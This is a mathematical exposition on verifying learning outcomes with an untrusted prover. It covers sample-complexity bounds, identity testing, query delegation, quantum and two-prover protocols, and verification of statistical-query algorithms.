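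The lower bound is that a reliable tester needs order √m examples if R_m(F, P_ref) is above 4ε and m is at least of order 1/ε². To prove this, Bun and colleagues draw m points from the reference distribution and split them into two groups by coin toss. Because R_m(F, P_ref) is high, F probably contains a function whose frequency differs by more than 2ε between the groups. At least one group must then be more than ε from the reference distribution, so a tester that samples from that group should reject. But each group has about m/2 points, so a tester that draws far fewer than √m examples will almost never draw the same point twice, and its sample will look just like fresh draws from the reference distribution.

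### From a tester to a verification protocol

For labelled examples, the useful distinguishers are the error functions of the hypotheses in the class. The error function of a hypothesis h equals 1 on the pair (x, y) if h(x) ≠ y and 0 otherwise, so the probability that it equals 1 is the loss of h. The fooling distance between two distributions against all these error functions is therefore the largest amount by which any hypothesis's loss differs between them.

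Given an identity tester against the error functions, the protocol is short:

1. The prover sends a description D′ of the distribution of labelled examples, with a hypothesis h.
2. The verifier computes the loss of every hypothesis on D′, which takes no data, and rejects if h doesn't have the lowest one.
3. The verifier runs the tester on its own examples, with D′ as the reference distribution and ε/2 as the distance.
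4. If the tester accepts, the verifier outputs h.

When the tester accepts correctly, each loss under D′ is within ε/2 of its true value. The loss of h is then at most ε above the lowest in the class, for the same reason as with Mutreja and Shafer's table of cells. This verifier tests only the accuracy of the losses, whereas theirs tests the accuracy of the whole table.

A cheating prover may send any description, so the tester has to work for every reference distribution. In return, the protocol is complete and sound for every distribution of examples.

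The honest prover, however, has to know D exactly, whereas in PAC verification it has only samples. Bun and colleagues consider this simplification harmless for their purpose, since they count only the verifier's examples. But a prover that learns D from samples will send a slightly wrong description of it, and their definition doesn't require a tester to accept one. They also don't limit the length of the description or the verifier's time computing losses. They suspect that doubly efficient versions exist for particular classes but don't construct any.

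Many known testers handle only inputs without labels, such as points on a line. Bun and colleagues show how to apply them to labelled examples. Suppose the prover describes the potassium levels of ill and well patients. The verifier makes three checks:

- It compares the share of ill patients in its sample with the share in the description.
- It mixes real potassium levels from ill patients with simulated levels for well patients, which it draws from the description. It uses the described shares of ill and well patients for the mixture and tests whether the result matches the described levels of all patients together.
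- It does the same with real levels from well patients and simulated levels for ill ones.

An accurate description passes all three checks with high probability. If the description misstates some hypothesis's loss by more than 3ε, then either the described share of ill patients is wrong by more than ε/2, or the fooling distance between one of the mixtures and the described levels is more than ε. The procedure uses twice as many examples as the original tester, plus on the order of log(1/δ)/ε² more.

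### Intervals and rectangles

For unions of k intervals, *Testing Identity of Structured Distributions* (2014) had already given a tester that needs order √k/ε² samples, and proved that this is optimal up to a constant factor. If the described distribution is continuous, the verifier can replace each potassium level with its percentile in that distribution. If the description is accurate, the percentiles are uniform. A union of k intervals of levels becomes a union of k intervals of percentiles, so the verifier only has to test whether such unions have the probabilities they would have under the uniform distribution.

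With this tester, Bun and colleagues' verifier needs on the order of √k·log(1/δ)/ε² examples. Mutreja and Shafer's protocol needs more by a factor of 1/√ε, which is about 3 at ε = 10% and 10 at ε = 1%.

The improvement matters more for the point at which verification starts to save data. The following estimate isn't in either paper. As in the earlier comparison with learning, it sets unstated constants to 1 and leaves out δ. The verifier runs the interval tester twice at distance ε/6 and estimates the share of one label to within ε/60, which takes

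(72√k + 3,600)/ε²

examples. A learner needs 2k/ε², so the two are equal at about 4,100 intervals, whatever ε is. For the older protocol, the break-even point was about 78,000 intervals at ε = 10% and rose as ε shrank. With a million intervals and ε = 10%, the new verifier needs about 7.6 million examples instead of 56 million. These figures assume that the interval tester has the same constant as an ordinary identity tester, which may be too optimistic.

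The second protocol is for unions of k disjoint rectangles in n dimensions. With n = 2, for example, each rectangle could be a range of blood pressure combined with a range of age. No earlier protocol covered this class. The verifier needs

k^(6/7) · logⁿ(k)

examples, multiplied by a power of 1/ε that depends on n. For a fixed number of dimensions and a fixed ε, this grows more slowly than the number needed for learning, which is at least of order k.

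The saving exists only for extremely large k. In two dimensions, even without the factor for ε, k^(6/7)·log²(k) exceeds k until there are about 3 × 10²⁴ rectangles, except for the first few values of k. The power of 1/ε also comes from a bound proportional to n²·2^(2^(n+1)), which is already 1,024 for n = 2.

These numbers may reflect the choice of tester more than the class. The protocol relies on a 2024 tester by Diakonikolas, Kane and Liu for a harder problem, in which the tester has only samples from two unknown distributions. The verifier has a full description of one of the distributions but uses it only to generate samples. A tester that made better use of the description might need far fewer examples.

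### From a verification protocol to a tester

Mutreja and Shafer proved their √d/ε² lower bound by turning a verification protocol into a test of whether labels are random noise, with inputs drawn uniformly from a shattered set. Bun and colleagues extend the construction to any fixed input distribution. Their reference distribution draws inputs from that distribution and labels them by fair coin tosses. As before, the tester runs the protocol by simulating the honest prover on the reference distribution and giving the verifier examples from the unknown distribution D. Here the protocol runs with accuracy ε/4. The tester accepts only if the verifier outputs a hypothesis whose error rate on the order of log(1/δ)/ε² fresh examples is at least 1/2 − ε/4.

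The new step covers the case where D is more than ε from the reference distribution in fooling distance against the error functions. Some hypothesis then has a loss more than ε above or below 1/2. The class also contains that hypothesis's opposite, so the lowest loss in the class is below 1/2 − ε. A sound verifier therefore either rejects or outputs a hypothesis with a loss below 1/2 − 3ε/4, and the tester can detect either outcome.

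This argument requires soundness for every D but completeness only for the chosen distribution of inputs. It therefore applies to what Bun and colleagues call testable verification, in which the verifier may reject an honest prover if the inputs don't follow an assumed distribution.

Replacing the class with its error functions doesn't change the Rademacher complexity here, because a fair coin toss stays fair when it is flipped according to a random label. The lower bound for testing therefore also applies to verification. If R_m is above 4ε for the assumed inputs and m is at least of order 1/ε⁴, a testable verifier needs order √m examples. The condition on m ensures that the order 1/ε² examples used to measure the error rate are a small part of the total.

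For inputs drawn uniformly from a shattered set of size d, the complexity is about 0.8·√(d/m) once m is much larger than d. It stays above 4ε until m reaches about 0.04·d/ε², so the lower bound for verification is of order √d/ε. The new bound is weaker than Mutreja and Shafer's √d/ε², but it applies to every distribution of inputs, including those that never produce a large shattered set.

### Why the equivalence is only mild

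Bun and colleagues call the relationship between testing and verification a "mild equivalence" because the second reduction only partly reverses the first. The first requires a tester for every possible reference distribution to build a protocol that works for all distributions, while the second turns a protocol into a tester for just a single distribution of inputs with coin-toss labels. A class could therefore take little data to verify even if testing for some other reference distribution takes a lot.

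A protocol built from a tester always outputs a member of the class, so it is a proper verifier. Goldwasser and colleagues' lower bound for proper verifiers therefore also applies to testers. For their class of balanced functions, any tester that works for all reference distributions needs on the order of d examples, because one that needed fewer would give a proper verifier that violates the bound. These bounds on testing don't determine how many fewer examples a verifier could use if it were improper, meaning that it may output a hypothesis outside the class.

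### What the quadratic gap leaves open

Suppose that for some class and distribution of inputs, the Rademacher complexity becomes small at around m = 1,000,000. Ignoring constants, the bounds then put the number of examples needed for testing, and for testable verification, anywhere between 1,000 and a million. A million examples would be enough to learn a good hypothesis without a prover, so we can't tell from the bounds whether the prover saves the verifier nearly all of its data or none of it.

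The constants widen the range further. The upper bound requires a complexity of at most ε/16, while the lower bound requires one above 4ε, which is 64 times as large. Where the complexity falls like 1/√m, m is therefore about 4,100 times as large in the upper bound as in the lower bound.

No better proof could close the gap between the upper and lower bounds using Rademacher complexity alone. For unions of k intervals with uniform inputs, the complexity is still 1 at m = k, and order √k examples are enough for testing at a fixed ε, which matches the lower bound. For the class of balanced functions, the complexity becomes small once m reaches about d·log d, but testing takes order d examples, which matches the upper bound up to a logarithmic factor. The two classes have nearly the same Rademacher complexity, yet testing balanced functions takes roughly the square of the number of examples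 needed to test unions of intervals.

Something similar seems to hold for improper verifiers. If the argument about a random class of 2^d functions on d² inputs is right, functions in the class can fit random labels almost perfectly on d/2 inputs. The Rademacher lower bound is then only of order √d samples, while verification takes order d.

Bun and colleagues leave open which quantity exactly determines how many samples testing needs. They point out that it would have to agree with known results for ordinary identity testing, where F contains every function. In that case, the number of samples is roughly what you get by raising each probability in the reference distribution to the power 2/3, adding the results and raising the sum to the power 3/2. For n equally likely outcomes this gives √n, but it can be much smaller when a few outcomes have most of the probability.

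## What else can a prover save the verifier?

The bounds on verification count every example equally, although an example's label may cost far more than its input. A hospital may have millions of stored scans, but each diagnosis takes a radiologist's time. Other buyers have plenty of labelled data but lack the computing power to find the best hypothesis. A prover can help in both cases, even if verification takes as many examples as learning.

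### Labels

Goldwasser and colleagues describe a method they call query delegation, in which the prover supplies most of the labels. They assume that the verifier can easily draw unlabelled inputs and that the prover can find the label of any input it receives. They also assume that a fixed function determines every label, though this function need not be in the hypothesis class.

1. The verifier draws k = 4·ln(2/δ)/ε labelled examples, rounded up, and a much larger number of unlabelled inputs. Together they are enough for uniform convergence to within ε/4.
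2. It removes the labels from the k examples, shuffles all the inputs together and sends them to the prover.
3. The prover returns a label for every input.
4. The verifier compares the prover's labels with the k labels it already knows, and rejects if any of them differ. Otherwise it finds the hypothesis in the class with the fewest errors on the prover's labels and outputs it.

For ε = δ = 5%, the verifier needs 296 labels, whatever the VC dimension d. But ignoring constants, it needs 16 times as many inputs as a learner, because it works to an accuracy of ε/4 rather than ε. For d = 1,000, the verifier needs 6.4 million inputs, while a learner needs 400,000 labelled examples.

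The prover can't tell which labels the verifier knows, but a few false labels will probably go undetected. If the prover gives 1,000 false labels among the 6.4 million, the verifier catches it less than 5% of the time, but those labels change any hypothesis's error rate by less than 0.02 percentage points. To change an error rate by ε/4, the prover has to give 80,000 false labels, and the verifier then catches it more than 97% of the time.

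The proof of soundness therefore allows for false labels on up to a fraction ε/4 of the inputs. Let h be the verifier's choice and g any other hypothesis in the class. The true loss of h is at most ε/4 above its error rate on the correctly labelled sample, and the false labels can lower its measured error rate by another ε/4. The same two errors can raise the measured error rate of g above its true loss by up to ε/2, so the loss of h is at most ε above the loss of g.

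This protocol would fail if the labels were noisy. If the verifier's radiologist and the prover's radiologist disagree on 5% of scans, an honest prover has about a one in four million chance of passing all 296 checks.

Goldwasser and colleagues also reduce how much data the verifier has to send when the inputs are uniformly random bit strings. They use a pseudorandom generator, which expands a short random seed into a long sequence of random-looking strings. For each labelled input x, the verifier chooses a seed and a secret position i in the sequence. It flips each bit of x once for every 1 that the first i strings have in that place, and sends the result with the seed. The prover applies the generated strings to this result in the same way, one at a time, and keeps the string it gets after each step. This gives a sequence of inputs with x at position i. In the example above, each of the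 296 messages would stand for about 21,600 inputs.

Because x is uniformly random, the string that the verifier sends is also uniformly random, whichever position it chose. The string therefore contains no information about the position, so even a prover with unlimited computing power can't find it. The quality of the generator matters only for learning, because error rates on the generated inputs have to be close to the true losses.

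In another version, the prover publishes its labels once for anyone to check. The inputs come from a public source of randomness that the prover doesn't control. A reader who can look up labels picks about 4·ln(2/δ)/ε of the inputs at random, checks their labels, and then learns from the whole published set. This could suit a laboratory that wants others to check its results years later.

### Computing time

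In query delegation, the verifier still has to find the best hypothesis itself, which can take too long even with little data. Suppose the class contains every rule that uses at most 5 of 1,000 yes-or-no features. Its VC dimension is at most 74, so on the order of 7,400 examples are enough to learn it at ε = 10%. But there are about 8 trillion ways to choose the five features, and a straightforward search has to try them all.

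In the general protocol of *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning*, the prover does this search on a full learning sample from the verifier. The prover has to show that its proposed hypothesis has an error rate on this sample at most ε/2 above the lowest in the class. This is a claim about a fixed computation that runs every hypothesis on every example, counts the errors, and compares the lowest count with that of the proposed hypothesis.

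The prover supports the claim with an interactive proof for computations that Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum developed. It treats the computation as a layered circuit. The prover states the final result, and a randomised exchange reduces each claim about one layer to a claim about the layer below, until only a claim about the inputs remains, which the verifier can check against its sample. The verifier's time depends mainly on the sample size and the number of layers, which is small because the circuit can evaluate all the hypotheses in parallel. A false claim passes one run with probability at most 1/2, so five runs reduce this below 5%.

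The protocol is not doubly efficient, because the honest prover's running time grows with the number of hypotheses, while the verifier's grows with the logarithm of that number. In the example, the prover has to evaluate each of up to 3.5 × 10²² rules on 7,400 examples.

*On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* shows that if the prover has unlimited computing power, this method works even for the class of all functions computed by circuits of a given polynomial size. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn this class alone, even if it can make membership queries and some circuit of that size makes no errors. With the prover's help, a polynomial-time verifier obtains a circuit nearly as accurate as the best one of that size.

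A second protocol combines the proof of computation with query delegation. The verifier keeps 8·ln(2/δ)/ε labelled examples, mixes their inputs into a full-size unlabelled sample, sends it to the prover, and checks the labels the prover returns. The prover also sends a hypothesis and proves that it is nearly the best on the sample with those labels. For ε = δ = 5%, the verifier needs about 590 labels, for any finite class and any distribution of inputs. The paper concludes that PAC verification becomes trivial unless the honest prover has to be efficient.

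Mutreja and Shafer's √d lower bound, one of two that seem to conflict with using a constant number of labels, doesn't apply here because it relies on labels that are pure noise. In this setting a fixed function determines the labels, and the prover can look them up. Unlabelled inputs alone wouldn't be enough to avoid the bound, because its proof draws inputs uniformly from a known set, so a verifier could already generate as many as it liked.

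The other bound is that a proper verifier needs order d examples for Goldwasser and colleagues' random class of balanced functions. Every label there is 1, so fixed labels don't help. The verifier in that proof lacks information about which inputs occur. The second protocol is also proper, but it gets this information from its order d/ε² unlabelled inputs, which the count of 590 leaves out.

### Quantum data

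A prover may also have a kind of data that the verifier can't use. *Classical Verification of Quantum Learning* (Caro, Hinsche and colleagues, 2023) considers a prover with a quantum computer and a verifier with an ordinary one.

Their main class consists of parities. An input is a string of n bits, and a parity function outputs 1 if an odd number of the bits in a fixed set of positions are 1. There are 2ⁿ parities, one for each set. Researchers believe that no efficient algorithm can find the best parity from random examples when the labels are noisy.

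For each parity s, let c(s) be the probability that it agrees with the label minus the probability that it disagrees. The parity's loss is then (1 − c(s))/2. If the inputs are uniformly random and a fixed function determines the labels, the squares of all 2ⁿ coefficients c(s) add up to 1.

The prover receives quantum states that each combine all 2ⁿ inputs with their labels. Measuring such a state directly gives one ordinary random example. If the prover first applies a standard operation, the Hadamard gate, to every quantum bit, half of the measurements give a parity instead, and each parity s appears among these with probability c(s)², so parities that predict the labels well turn up often. A file of recorded examples can't replace these states, because each state covers every possible input.

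The verifier must again rule out a better parity than the one the prover offers, and Caro and colleagues do this using the fixed total of the squared coefficients. The prover sends a list of all parities with non-zero coefficients. The verifier estimates each coefficient from random examples and adds up the squares. If the total is close to 1, no parity outside the list can have a large coefficient, so the verifier outputs the best one on the list.

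For example, suppose the labels follow a hidden parity, except that they are flipped whenever three particular bits are all 1. The hidden parity has a loss of 12.5% and a coefficient of 3/4. Seven other parities have coefficients of 1/4 or −1/4, and the rest have coefficients of zero. The squares of these coefficients add up to 9/16 + 7 × 1/16 = 1. A prover who wants the verifier to accept a parity with a loss of 37.5% has to leave the hidden one off the list, so the squares add up to only 7/16 and the verifier rejects.

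The protocol needs a short list, so Caro and colleagues assume that every non-zero coefficient has magnitude at least ϑ. There can then be at most 1/ϑ² of them, and the verifier needs on the order of log(1/(δϑ²))/(ε⁴ϑ⁴) random examples. This number doesn't depend on n, but it can be very large. For the list of eight parities, with ε = 10% and δ = 5%, the verifier needs about two billion examples to reach the accuracy that the protocol prescribes.

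A coarser check would be enough under the same assumption, although the paper doesn't use it. Leaving out any parity with a non-zero coefficient lowers the total by at least ϑ², which is 1/16 here, so the verifier only has to detect a gap of that size. By a similar calculation, this takes fewer than half a million examples.

If the labels are noisy, the squared coefficients no longer add up to 1. Noise that flips 10% of the labels multiplies every coefficient by 0.8, so the total falls to 0.64. Caro and colleagues assume that the verifier knows the total in advance, at least to within a narrow range. Without this knowledge, the verifier can't tell noise from a missing parity. In the example, a complete list would also give a total of 7/16 if noise flipped about 17% of the labels. They show that significantly relaxing the assumption makes the verifier much less efficient.

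The noisy case also requires a new kind of quantum data. Each time the prover asks for a state, the source chooses a label for every input at random, according to the noise, and supplies the state for the resulting function. Nobody knows whether the usual quantum examples would be enough. There is better evidence that the prover is necessary in the noisy case. If learning noisy parities is hard, learning remains hard for an ordinary computer even under the paper's assumption on the distribution. Caro and colleagues know of no such result for the noise-free version when the learner has random examples.

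Quantum data hardly help when the distribution can be arbitrary. Learning a class of VC dimension d takes as many quantum examples as ordinary ones, up to logarithmic factors. The √d lower bound for verifiers also holds with a quantum prover, because the tester used in the proof can simulate that prover.

### A second prover

*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) studies a verifier that must choose the better of two given models. It can question two provers, at least one of whom is honest, but it doesn't know which. The provers might be rival sellers who each offer one of the models and want to expose the other. In one of the paper's examples, the models predict how proteins interact, and finding one true answer may require making the proteins and imaging them with an electron microscope.

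To choose one of two models with loss at most η above that of the better one, the verifier samples on the order of 1/η² inputs and sends them to both provers. Each prover reports the true label of every input and the outputs of both models. If the reports agree, they are correct, because one of the provers is honest. If they differ, the verifier looks up one disputed value to find out which prover lied, then uses the other prover's report for everything else.

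The verifier therefore needs at most one true label, however small η is. With a single prover, it would have to spot-check the labels as in query delegation, which takes on the order of 1/η true labels. For η = 1%, ignoring constants, that is 100 experiments instead of at most one.

A second prover also makes PAC verification much easier. The paper doesn't prove this, but the argument is simple. Each prover proposes a hypothesis from the class, and the verifier runs both on one test set and keeps the one with fewer errors. If the honest prover's hypothesis is within ε/2 of the best in the class, and the test set measures both losses to within ε/4, the verifier's choice is ε-good. At ε = 5% and 95% confidence, this takes about 14,000 labelled examples for any d, even if the labels are noisy.

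With two provers, the √d lower bound doesn't apply, because its proof uses a single prover who acts as though the labels were noise. If there were a second, honest prover, it would send the hidden rule. But this approach needs a stronger assumption. If both provers lie in the same way, or neither has enough data to find a good hypothesis, the verifier gets only the better of two poor hypotheses.

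### Two models that are both very good

Choosing between two models is harder when both are almost always right. If one errs on one input in a billion and the other on two in a billion, a random sample of reasonable size will probably contain no errors from either model. For the case where all d-bit inputs are equally likely, Canetti and colleagues give a protocol that still selects a model whose loss is at most 1 + ε times that of the better one.

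The verifier only needs to check inputs on which the two models disagree, since all other inputs add the same amount to both losses. If the labels are 0 or 1, exactly one model is right on each disagreement. If one model's loss is at least 1.2 times the other's, the better model is right on at least 54.5% of the disagreements. Among 725 random disagreements, it will then be right more often than the other model with probability at least 95%, however rarely the models disagree.

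The provers have to find these disagreements and convince the verifier that the selection is random. In effect, the verifier picks a random number r and asks for the r-th disagreement in a fixed order. To check the answer, it needs to know how many disagreements come before that input. If the provers give different counts for some range of inputs, the verifier can ask both for the counts in each half. The counts must differ on at least one half, so the verifier continues with a half where they differ. After at most d steps, a single input remains, and the verifier can tell who lied by running both models on it.

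The complete protocol uses one query to the truth and communication polynomial in d and 1/ε. For other loss functions and other known input distributions, the factor 1 + ε becomes 3 + ε. The verifier needs to know the distribution. If it has only samples from the distribution, or only random labelled examples of the truth, it needs at least about 1/η samples to get within η of the better model.

The provers may have to do exponential work, and Canetti and colleagues prove that no general protocol avoids this if the models are black boxes. Even if everyone can read the models' code, deciding whether two models ever disagree can be as hard as deciding whether a logical formula has a solution. For instance, if one model outputs 1 exactly when its input solves the formula and the other always outputs 0, the two disagree only on the formula's solutions.

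The paper also states that a verifier with a single prover would need the true labels of almost all inputs to match this accuracy. The difficulty is finding the inputs on which the two models disagree. A lone prover can choose to show the verifier only those where its preferred model is right, and no second prover contradicts it. A verifier that could run both models on every input would find the disagreements itself and need only about 1/ε² true labels, so the comparison makes sense only for a verifier that can't do this.

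### Checking a claimed score

With one seller, a buyer may also want to check a more modest claim, such as that a model answers 90% of questions acceptably. Couteau and colleagues show that the seller can take over most of the grading but can't reduce the number of fresh questions the buyer needs. The seller's help matters most when grading requires human experts.

Suppose she wants to accept the claim if it is within 1 percentage point of the truth and reject it if it is off by more than 5. The gap g between the two limits is 4 points. In the simplest protocol, she draws order 1/g² questions and sends them to the seller, who returns a grade for each of the model's answers. She checks that the average grade is close to the claim and regrades order 1/g of the answers herself.

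We can divide the gap into three equal parts. One covers sampling error when the claim is true, another covers it when the claim is false, and the third is the amount by which a dishonest seller has to falsify the average. If each step may fail with probability 5%, the buyer needs about 10,400 questions but grades only 225 of the answers herself. A seller with a false claim has to change more than 1.3% of the grades, so the buyer will probably find a changed grade among the answers she checks.

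Couteau and colleagues prove that these orders of growth are the best possible. The verifier has to grade at least order 1/g answers, and the two parties together at least order 1/g². So the honest seller needs to grade only a sample too, but as a result no such protocol can guarantee that he always passes.

The buyer can also generate fewer questions herself if a program produces them from random seeds. She sends the seller a short description of many seeds, and the seller generates the questions and grades the answers. She generates only the questions she checks, which number on the order of 1/g. The result applies only to the program's questions, and real users may ask different ones.

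Expert graders don't always agree, so a protocol that rejects at the first mismatch would fail many honest sellers. Couteau and colleagues give a version that tolerates some disagreement. If κ is the average difference between the two parties' grades, this version works as long as the gap g is greater than 2κ. The seller then grades on the order of 1/(g − 2κ)² answers and the buyer on the order of g/(g − 2κ)². With a gap of 4 points and graders who disagree on 1% of answers, both parties have to grade four times as many answers as they would with perfect agreement. At 2% disagreement, the protocol gives no guarantee for that gap.

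## How can the output of a statistical query algorithm be verified?

A company that trains a neural network usually can't show that its network is nearly the best of its kind, because nobody knows how to find the best one. The training method may still work well in practice, and so may many methods for grouping similar data or planning deliveries. To cover such cases, Mutreja and Shafer compare the verifier's output with that of a particular algorithm A instead of the best hypothesis in a class. The guarantee becomes

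L(h) ≤ E[L(h_A)] + ε,

where h_A is the output of A, and E[L(h_A)] is its average loss over A's random choices and the answers it gets about D. Completeness and soundness otherwise stay the same. If A is a good agnostic learner for a class H, its average loss is close to L(H), so verifying a class is a special case. If A is a mediocre algorithm, the buyer only learns that her hypothesis is about as good as A's usual output.

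The loss of A can vary from run to run. Suppose A starts its search at a random point and ends with a loss of 10% in half of its runs and 30% in the other half. A buyer with too little data to run A can't know which loss she would have got by running it herself, so Mutreja and Shafer use the average, which is 20% here. With ε at 5 percentage points, the verifier may output a hypothesis with a loss of up to 25%. A single honest run of A would miss this target half of the time.

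### Statistical queries and regions

Mutreja and Shafer's protocol works for algorithms that learn about the data only through statistical queries, a model Kearns introduced. A statistical query is a yes-or-no question about one data point, such as "is this patient ill?". An oracle returns the probability that the answer is yes, to within a tolerance τ. If 23% of patients are ill and τ is 2 percentage points, the oracle may return any number from 21% to 25%. The algorithm sends its queries in batches and can choose each batch based on the answers to earlier ones. Ngo and Kim (2026) write in *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* that most learning algorithms fit this model, including gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks. The main exception is learning parities.

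Suppose a batch contains three queries, for the share of patients who are over 60, the share who smoke and the share who are ill. These events overlap and divide the patients into eight regions, shown here with invented shares.

| Over 60 | Smokes | Ill | Share of patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 6% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 4% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 10% |
| Yes | No | No | 20% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 4% |
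| No | Yes | No | 16% |
| No | No | Yes | 3% |
| No | No | No | 37% |

The answer to each query is a sum of these shares. For example, the share of patients over 60 is 6 + 4 + 10 + 20 = 40%. Similarly, 30% smoke and 23% are ill.

The partition size s of a batch is the number of regions into which its queries divide the data space. It is eight here, but it would be four if the queries were "over 60", "over 70" and "over 80", because everyone over 80 is also over 70 and over 60. The VC dimension of a batch is never larger than its partition size, and equals it only if the batch contains every union of its regions.

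A table of region probabilities is useful because we can answer many queries from it. The eight regions above can form 2⁸ = 256 events. If the table is within τ of the true probabilities in total variation distance, it gives the probability of each event to within τ.

### Running the algorithm with the prover's answers

The verifier first draws two samples. It uses one to test the prover's answers and the other to compare hypotheses at the end. The protocol then goes as follows:

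1. The verifier runs A until A issues a batch of queries. It works out the regions for the batch and sends them to the prover.
2. The prover estimates the probability of each region from its own data and returns the table.
3. The verifier counts how many examples from its first sample fall in each region. It runs an identity tester at distance τ to compare these counts with the table, and rejects if the tester does.
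4. If the tester accepts, the verifier adds up the region probabilities to answer each query and passes the answers to A. It returns to step 1 if A issues another batch, and otherwise stores A's output.
5. The verifier runs A in this way k = 8·ln(4/δ)/ε times, rounded up. It outputs the hypothesis with the lowest error rate on the second sample.

The prover supplies only probabilities, not a hypothesis, and the verifier does all the computing that A requires. For ε = δ = 5%, the verifier runs A 702 times.

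The verifier needs so many runs because A may produce a good result only rarely. In an extreme case, A fails completely in 97% of its runs and makes no errors in the other 3%, so its average loss is 97%. Only the perfect runs have a loss no more than ε/2 above this average, so the verifier needs dozens of runs to be fairly sure of getting one. For the method that ends at 10% or 30% with equal probability, five runs would give a 97% chance of a good one.

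The proof uses Markov's inequality: a quantity that is never negative exceeds c times its average at most a fraction 1/c of the time. Let M be A's average loss when the prover's answers are accurate to within τ. The benchmark assumes nearly the least favourable answers that the tolerance allows, so M is at most ε/4 above it. Since M is at most 1, the loss of a run exceeds M + ε/4 with probability at most 1/(1 + ε/4). A run therefore ends within ε/2 of the benchmark with probability at least

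(ε/4)/(1 + ε/4) ≥ ε/8.

This last step should read "at least ε/8", as in the 2026 journal version, but the 2023 version misprints it as "at most ε/8". The bound holds for each run regardless of how the prover behaved in earlier runs, so the probability that all k runs miss the target is at most (1 − ε/8)^k ≤ δ/4.

The final comparison needs a small correction in both versions. Mutreja and Shafer estimate the loss of each stored hypothesis to within ε/2. The best run's loss may already be ε/2 above the benchmark, and choosing by estimated loss can add twice the estimation error, so the total could reach 3ε/2. Estimating the losses to within ε/4 keeps the total to at most ε, but requires four times as many examples in the second sample.

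### How many examples the protocol takes

Suppose A issues at most b batches per run, each with a partition size of at most s. Mutreja and Shafer prove that the verifier needs on the order of

√s·log(bk/δ)/τ² + log(k/δ)/ε²

examples, and they give the honest prover order s³/τ², up to logarithmic factors. The verifier uses the first term for the identity tests and the second for comparing the k hypotheses. The number of batches affects the verifier's data only through a logarithm.

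The saving is clearest when each batch contains all the events that d regions can form, so its VC dimension and partition size are both d. Answering all these queries without a prover takes on the order of d/τ² examples, because each of the 2^d answers has to be within τ of its true value. The verifier needs only on the order of √d/τ², apart from logarithmic factors and the examples for the final comparison. If d = 10,000, b = 100, τ = ε = δ = 5% and the unstated constants are set to 1, the verifier needs about 570,000 examples for all its runs, while answering a single batch without a prover takes 4 million.

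The factor of s³ in the number of examples the prover needs comes from a conservative analysis. The tester tolerates a total error of order τ/√s, and Mutreja and Shafer guarantee this by having the prover estimate each of the s regions to within τ/s^1.5. Bounding the total error directly, as in their protocol for unions of intervals, would take order s²/τ² examples for a single batch.

### Why one sample is enough for all the rounds

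With 702 runs of 100 batches each, the verifier tests 70,200 tables on the same sample. Drawing a new sample for each test would take far more data than the prover's help saves, but reusing one sample for so many tests is often unsafe.

Suppose an analyst has 1,000 examples and randomly splits the set of possible inputs in half 1,000 times. For each split, the analyst checks which half contains more of the examples. The final question is how often an input falls in the more crowded half in most of the splits. About 50% of fresh inputs do, compared with about 79% of the original examples, because each example helped to decide which half was more crowded. The analyst's answers to the earlier questions were accurate, but the answer to the final question from the sample is badly wrong because that question depends on the sample itself.

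In their proof, Mutreja and Shafer don't discuss this danger for the verifier's sample. The protocol seems to avoid it because the prover learns almost nothing about that sample, though they don't make this argument. The verifier's messages contain only regions, which depend on A's random choices and the prover's earlier answers. The prover also learns that the verifier has not yet rejected, but this information is the same in every round.

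Suppose the verifier runs every test but announces any rejection only at the end. Up to the first failed test, the prover receives the same messages as before. In this version, none of the tables depends on the verifier's sample, so the tester's usual guarantee applies to each table. If the prover sends any false tables, the tester rejects the first one with high probability. For an honest prover, the probabilities of a wrongful rejection add up over at most b·k tests, which is why the number of examples includes log(bk/δ).

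*Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (2026) makes a similar point about privacy. If the verifier's messages are independent of its sample, only its decision can reveal anything about the sample. So the verifier must not tell the prover which regions looked suspicious or how close a table came to failing. After a rejection, it should draw a new sample before interacting with the prover again.

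In the journal version, the protocol passes the verifier's sample to the routine that computes the regions. Mutreja and Shafer define that routine to use only the queries, which is necessary because the regions could otherwise reveal the sample. They also allow each test to fail with probability εδ/(4b). Over b·k tests, these probabilities add up to as much as 2δ·ln(4/δ), or about 44% at δ = 5%. Lowering the limit to δ/(4bk) fixes this, and the stated number of examples is already large enough for the lower limit.

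The honest prover's sample doesn't have the same protection. The prover's answers are frequencies from that sample, and A may use them to choose later queries, just as the analyst did. Mutreja and Shafer bound the prover's errors by adding up failure probabilities as if the batches didn't depend on its data. With many rounds, an honest prover might therefore send inaccurate tables and be rejected. It can avoid this by using fresh data for each batch, but it could then need up to b·k times as much data. Ngo and Kim cite methods that need less data to answer queries that depend on earlier answers.

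### What "as good as the algorithm" allows

A query has many valid answers, and A's output can depend on which one it gets. Mutreja and Shafer therefore have to specify an oracle for the benchmark. They choose one whose answers bring A's average loss to within ε/4 of the highest value that the tolerance allows.

This can make the guarantee much weaker than it sounds. Suppose A estimates the losses of two hypotheses, whose true losses are 12% and 20%, and outputs the one with the lower estimate. With exact answers, A always outputs the better hypothesis. But if τ is 5 percentage points, the oracle may return 17% for the better one and 15% for the other, so A outputs the worse one. The benchmark is then 20% instead of 12%. If τ is 3 points, the better hypothesis always gets the lower estimate, and the benchmark falls to 12%. With the smaller tolerance, the verifier needs nearly three times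 as many examples in the identity test.

A cheating prover can produce the same shift, and a tester that only has to detect errors above τ may miss it. The effect could be larger for an algorithm with many rounds, because a slightly wrong early answer can change what the algorithm does later. Training a neural network might then end at the worst result that a series of small errors can produce, and the benchmark would include that result.

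The theorem couldn't allow every valid oracle as a benchmark. In the journal version, Mutreja and Shafer describe an algorithm that asks for the probability of an event that never happens. The correct answer is 0, but the oracle may return any number up to τ, including a tiny one whose digits encode the best hypothesis for the algorithm to read. Formally, this algorithm solves any learning problem with one query, although no real oracle would encode the answer this way. They mention a more natural benchmark, in which the oracle answers each query with the event's frequency in a fresh sample, but their theorem doesn't use it.

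### When the number of regions explodes

A batch of n queries can have up to 2ⁿ regions. Suppose a hospital records 40 yes-or-no features of each patient, and A asks for the share of patients with each feature. If every combination of features can occur, there are 2⁴⁰ regions, or about 1.1 trillion. With τ = 5%, and ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the identity tester needs about 420 million examples. Without a prover, about 1,500 examples are enough to estimate all 40 shares to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality.

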